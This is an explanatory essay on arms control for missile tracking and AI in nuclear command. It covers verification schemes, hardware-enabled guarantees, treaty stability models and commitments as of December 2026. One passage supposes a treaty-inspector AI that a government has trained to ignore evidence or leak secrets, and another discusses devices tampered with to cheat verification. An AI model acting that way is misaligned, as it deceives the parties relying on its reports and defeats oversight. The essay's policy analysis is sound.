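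In "Dual Use Deception" (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examine how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses of such dual-use technology, and how deeply it is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need more access when the uses are hard to distinguish, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely integrated. Arms control is hardest when both conditions hold.

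Interceptors do fairly well on both tests because they have no civilian use and sit at a few sites. AI does badly on both. Fujimoto and Benz compare it with biology, where research is spread across many private laboratories and mostly has peaceful uses. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and still has no formal verification system.

### Proving that satellites are not following launchers

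Suppose the United States has a network of radar satellites that it uses to find ships and army vehicles, and promises not to use it to follow Chinese missile launchers. China can already see how many satellites there are and where they go, but it wants to know what the Americans are doing with the data.

One option is for the United States to agree to switch off its satellites' radars over the area within 100 kilometres of each launcher garrison. A radar has to illuminate whatever it observes, so China could check compliance with receivers on the ground, without needing to see anything secret.

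A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour would take two and a half hours to reach the edge of the circle. At the road density Li used, and if the roads ran in random directions, about 70 of them would cross the boundary. The satellites would have to pick out the launcher from the lorries leaving on all those roads, because they could no longer follow it from its gate.

Ten such circles would cover about 3 per cent of China, which the United States might be able to accept. But optical satellites and hacked security cameras don't emit anything that China could detect. China also couldn't ask for circles around its secret sites without revealing roughly where they were, unless it added others around empty countryside. And the United States could turn the radars back on as soon as a crisis began. China would know immediately, but its launchers would then be no better hidden than they were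 before the agreement.

The other approach is to inspect the tracking records. Suppose 60 launchers are out among the 300,000 heavy lorries on Chinese roads, and the network is following 10,000 of these vehicles. If the Americans chose the vehicles at random, they would be following about two launchers. Following 30 would show that they are hunting for launchers.

To find out whether the United States has broken the treaty, someone has to compare American records with the launchers' true positions. Neither side could show its list to the other, but each might enter its list into a sealed computer that reported a violation only if at least eight launchers matched. If the United States were complying, the computer would still report a violation in about one of every 1,000 tests.

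This looks like the neutron measurement, but it has worse problems:

- China would have to put the location of every launcher into a machine that Americans had helped to build. A hidden flaw in it could give the United States most of what it needed for a disarming strike.
- The United States could run a second tracking program elsewhere on a copy of the same data, and leave it out of the records.
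- A failed test would tell the Americans that their tracking worked.

The last problem would be hard to eliminate by design. The United States may not know whether the vehicles it is following are launchers or decoys, and a Chinese accusation based on the test would confirm that many of them were real launchers.

Restricting which areas radars may scan is the more promising approach, because China could check it without American cooperation. It would make peacetime tracking harder and reassure China a little, but it could not show that the United States would be unable to track launchers in a war.

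### Could AI do the inspecting?

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command, says that states should explore using AI to verify disarmament. AI could help with large, fixed objects. For example, software could compare daily satellite pictures of every known interceptor site and report new construction sooner than human analysts would.

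Software that can count mobile launchers for a treaty can also find them for an attack. The INF Treaty's solution was to display the launchers at one base for a few hours. If AI could track them afterwards, the display would give an attacker a starting point, so better AI could make this method of verification too dangerous to use.

AI might also serve as a treaty inspector. Two governments could give a model access to secret records, let it report only whether it had found a violation, and then erase it, whereas a human inspector would remember the records. But controllable AI obeys its authorised commanders, who in this case would be two rival governments. Each would have to be sure that the other hadn't trained the model to ignore certain evidence or leak secrets.

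Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building verification into the hardware. Each AI chip would come with a small secure processor that could produce trustworthy records of what the chip had done and block forbidden computations. Because rival blocs may not trust each other's hardware, each could design and build its own processor to shared specifications. Every device would contain both processors and lock if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one wouldn't be enough to cheat.

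An international body would check some of the finished devices in detail. If it tested one in every 1,000 and someone had tampered with n of them, the chance of catching at least one would be

P = 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

Aarne and Petrie calculate that this kind of sampling has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one altered device if there are 1,000 of them. If there are 100, the chance is only about 10 per cent. Training a powerful model can take many thousands of chips, so sampling could catch a large secret programme. Running a finished model that recognises launchers could take far fewer chips, which would make it harder to catch.

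Aarne and Petrie also consider putting the processors into weapons, for example to show that a drone needs human permission before it attacks. They call this speculative, and they leave open how to stop a military from replacing the restricted processor with an ordinary one when a war begins.

The same scheme might support a broader promise not to develop technology that would undermine another country's nuclear deterrent. Missile defences would be fairly easy to include, but unforeseen technologies would be much harder, because checking for them could mean monitoring a country's entire research system. A country behind in AI would also be taking a risk by accepting a promise that covered only today's threats, because it might be too weak to renegotiate when a new threat appeared.

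### Would a pledge do just as well?

No court or police force can make a nuclear power obey a treaty. The United States left the ABM Treaty after giving six months' notice, and it spent years accusing Russia of breaking the INF Treaty before that treaty ended. Governments can agree on a non-binding pledge at a single meeting, which helps when the technology changes every few months.

A treaty can still add inspections and a notice period. In the United States it also needs two-thirds of the Senate, which usually means support from both parties. That gives a rival more reason to expect the next president to keep it.

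How much a notice period helps depends on what the treaty limits. If the United States withdrew from a cap on interceptors, China would have six months' warning plus the years the United States needed to build them. If the United States withdrew from a limit on tracking software, it could have a new program ready to run the day the limit ended. Binding rules therefore add the most when they cover equipment that takes a long time to build. A pledge to keep launch under human control may work nearly as well as a treaty, since inspectors could hardly verify compliance with a treaty and a state has little to gain by breaking either one.

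Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to examine whether states would stay in a broad AI agreement. In the model, two blocs can cooperate or race for dominance, and racing risks a catastrophe that harms both. They find that even a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both in the agreement, if winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power and the first to defect has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning.

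A rough version of the calculation shows where that number comes from. Let the present balance be worth 1, and let losing and catastrophe both be worth 0. If c is the chance of catastrophe, defecting is worth

(1 − c) × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 × (1 − c).

This is less than 1 when c is above about 11 per cent.

Solving the control problem could lead leaders to abandon a treaty they would otherwise keep. Suppose they put the risk of catastrophe at 15 per cent, with 10 points from losing control of AI and 5 from war. Defecting is then worth 0.96 times the present balance, so they stay in. If they learn to control AI, only the 5 points from war remain, defecting is worth 1.07 times the present balance, and they leave. Stability alone would then have to justify restraint. It might, if leaders thought a race was likely to end in nuclear war or cared less about winning. If they valued winning at only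 1.2 times the present balance, it would never be worth the gamble in this model.

Aarne and Petrie also compare agreements that states verify with agreements that chips enforce, and think the verified kind would usually be more stable. Under an enforced agreement, a state that secretly found a way around the rules could gain a long lead while its rival was still trying to unlock its own chips. If the states only verify compliance, the rival can respond as soon as it detects cheating.

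### Governments that want the advantage

The argument so far assumes that governments want their rivals to feel secure, but Vaddi doubts that the United States would accept a limit on submarine detection. He says the United States wants other countries to have stable second-strike forces, but if a nuclear war began, it would try to destroy those forces and would want the best detection it could get.

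Advocates of damage limitation argue that if deterrence fails, a government has a duty to save as many of its own people as it can. They also think allies will find American protection more credible if the United States would suffer less by defending them. Matthew Kroenig makes the related argument in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018) that nuclear superiority helps a state prevail in crises. But Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann find in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) that nuclear weapons are of little use for forcing other states to make concessions.

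The argument about saving lives is harder to dismiss. Suppose a nuclear war with China would kill 60 million Americans, and better tracking and interceptors would reduce this to 30 million. If the chance of war stayed the same, they would halve the expected number of American deaths. They would increase expected deaths only if they more than doubled the chance of war, or if China built enough new weapons to outweigh the gain.

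Nobody can measure how damage limitation affects the chance of war well enough to settle this. Arms control supporters can point to the threshold calculations, in which damage limitation makes each side more afraid of the other. Supporters of damage limitation can reply that a threshold matters only in an extreme crisis, and that American strength may prevent some crises from starting. China's response is easier to predict. It would probably build more launchers, because it has enlarged its arsenal quickly since 2020 and building launchers is cheaper than ensuring that all of them can be destroyed. Damage limitation is therefore unlikely to work against China in the long term, though it might work against North Korea.

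Some critics reject arms control altogether. Fujimoto and Benz cite the arguments that it can make war more likely by weakening the balance of power, and that it is futile because it leaves the underlying conflicts unresolved. A treaty on interceptors wouldn't resolve the dispute over Taiwan, but it could affect what each side thinks it has to do in the first hours of a crisis there.

### What binds states in December 2026

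New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, under its own counting rules. It expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits while the two countries worked on a replacement, but Donald Trump turned him down. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

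Those six months ended without a new agreement. As of December, the American government was not negotiating with Russia or China. It wants a deal that includes China, but China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. Trump also said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were a good thing.

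Commitments to human control are newer and mostly political. McGuire recalls suggesting in 2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear launch decisions, and Pentagon officials wondering why anyone would want to use it for that. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep "a human in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments.

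The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi is narrower, because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information that decision is based on. Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, wouldn't call it an agreement. Each government included the same sentence in its own account of the meeting, which he still considers a success by the standards of arms control with China.

Congress has put some of this into American law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. According to Vaddi, the act encourages AI in supporting roles such as combining sensor data, directs the Pentagon to make sure AI doesn't add to strategic risks, and refers to "positive human actions" in carrying out nuclear decisions. That wording could require a human at more stages than the statement with China does. But a later Congress can change the law, and no foreign government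 can enforce it.

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which demands human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, on 1 December 2025. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states, and *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained.

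The United States voted against it. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, saying it could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control".

Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 without deciding whether future rules would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

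On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. A state with fully controllable AI could sign a promise of human control and keep improving its ability to track a rival's missiles.

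Four days later, the 75 states in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons urged nuclear-armed countries to keep all their nuclear weapons under human control, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The treaty binds only its members, none of which has nuclear weapons.

None of the commitments in the table limits missile defences or the tracking of nuclear forces.

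| Commitment | Status in December 2026 | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| New START | Expired in February 2026 | No longer |
| 1971 US-Soviet agreement on reporting interference with warning systems | No end date | Yes, on the United States and Russia |
| Biden-Xi statement on human control | Made in November 2024 | No |
| American, British and French policies on human control | National policy | No |
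| US defence authorisation law | In force | Yes, but only within the United States |
| UN resolution 80/23 | Adopted in December 2025 | No |
| Shenzhen declaration | Made in November 2026 | No |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed by Britain | No |
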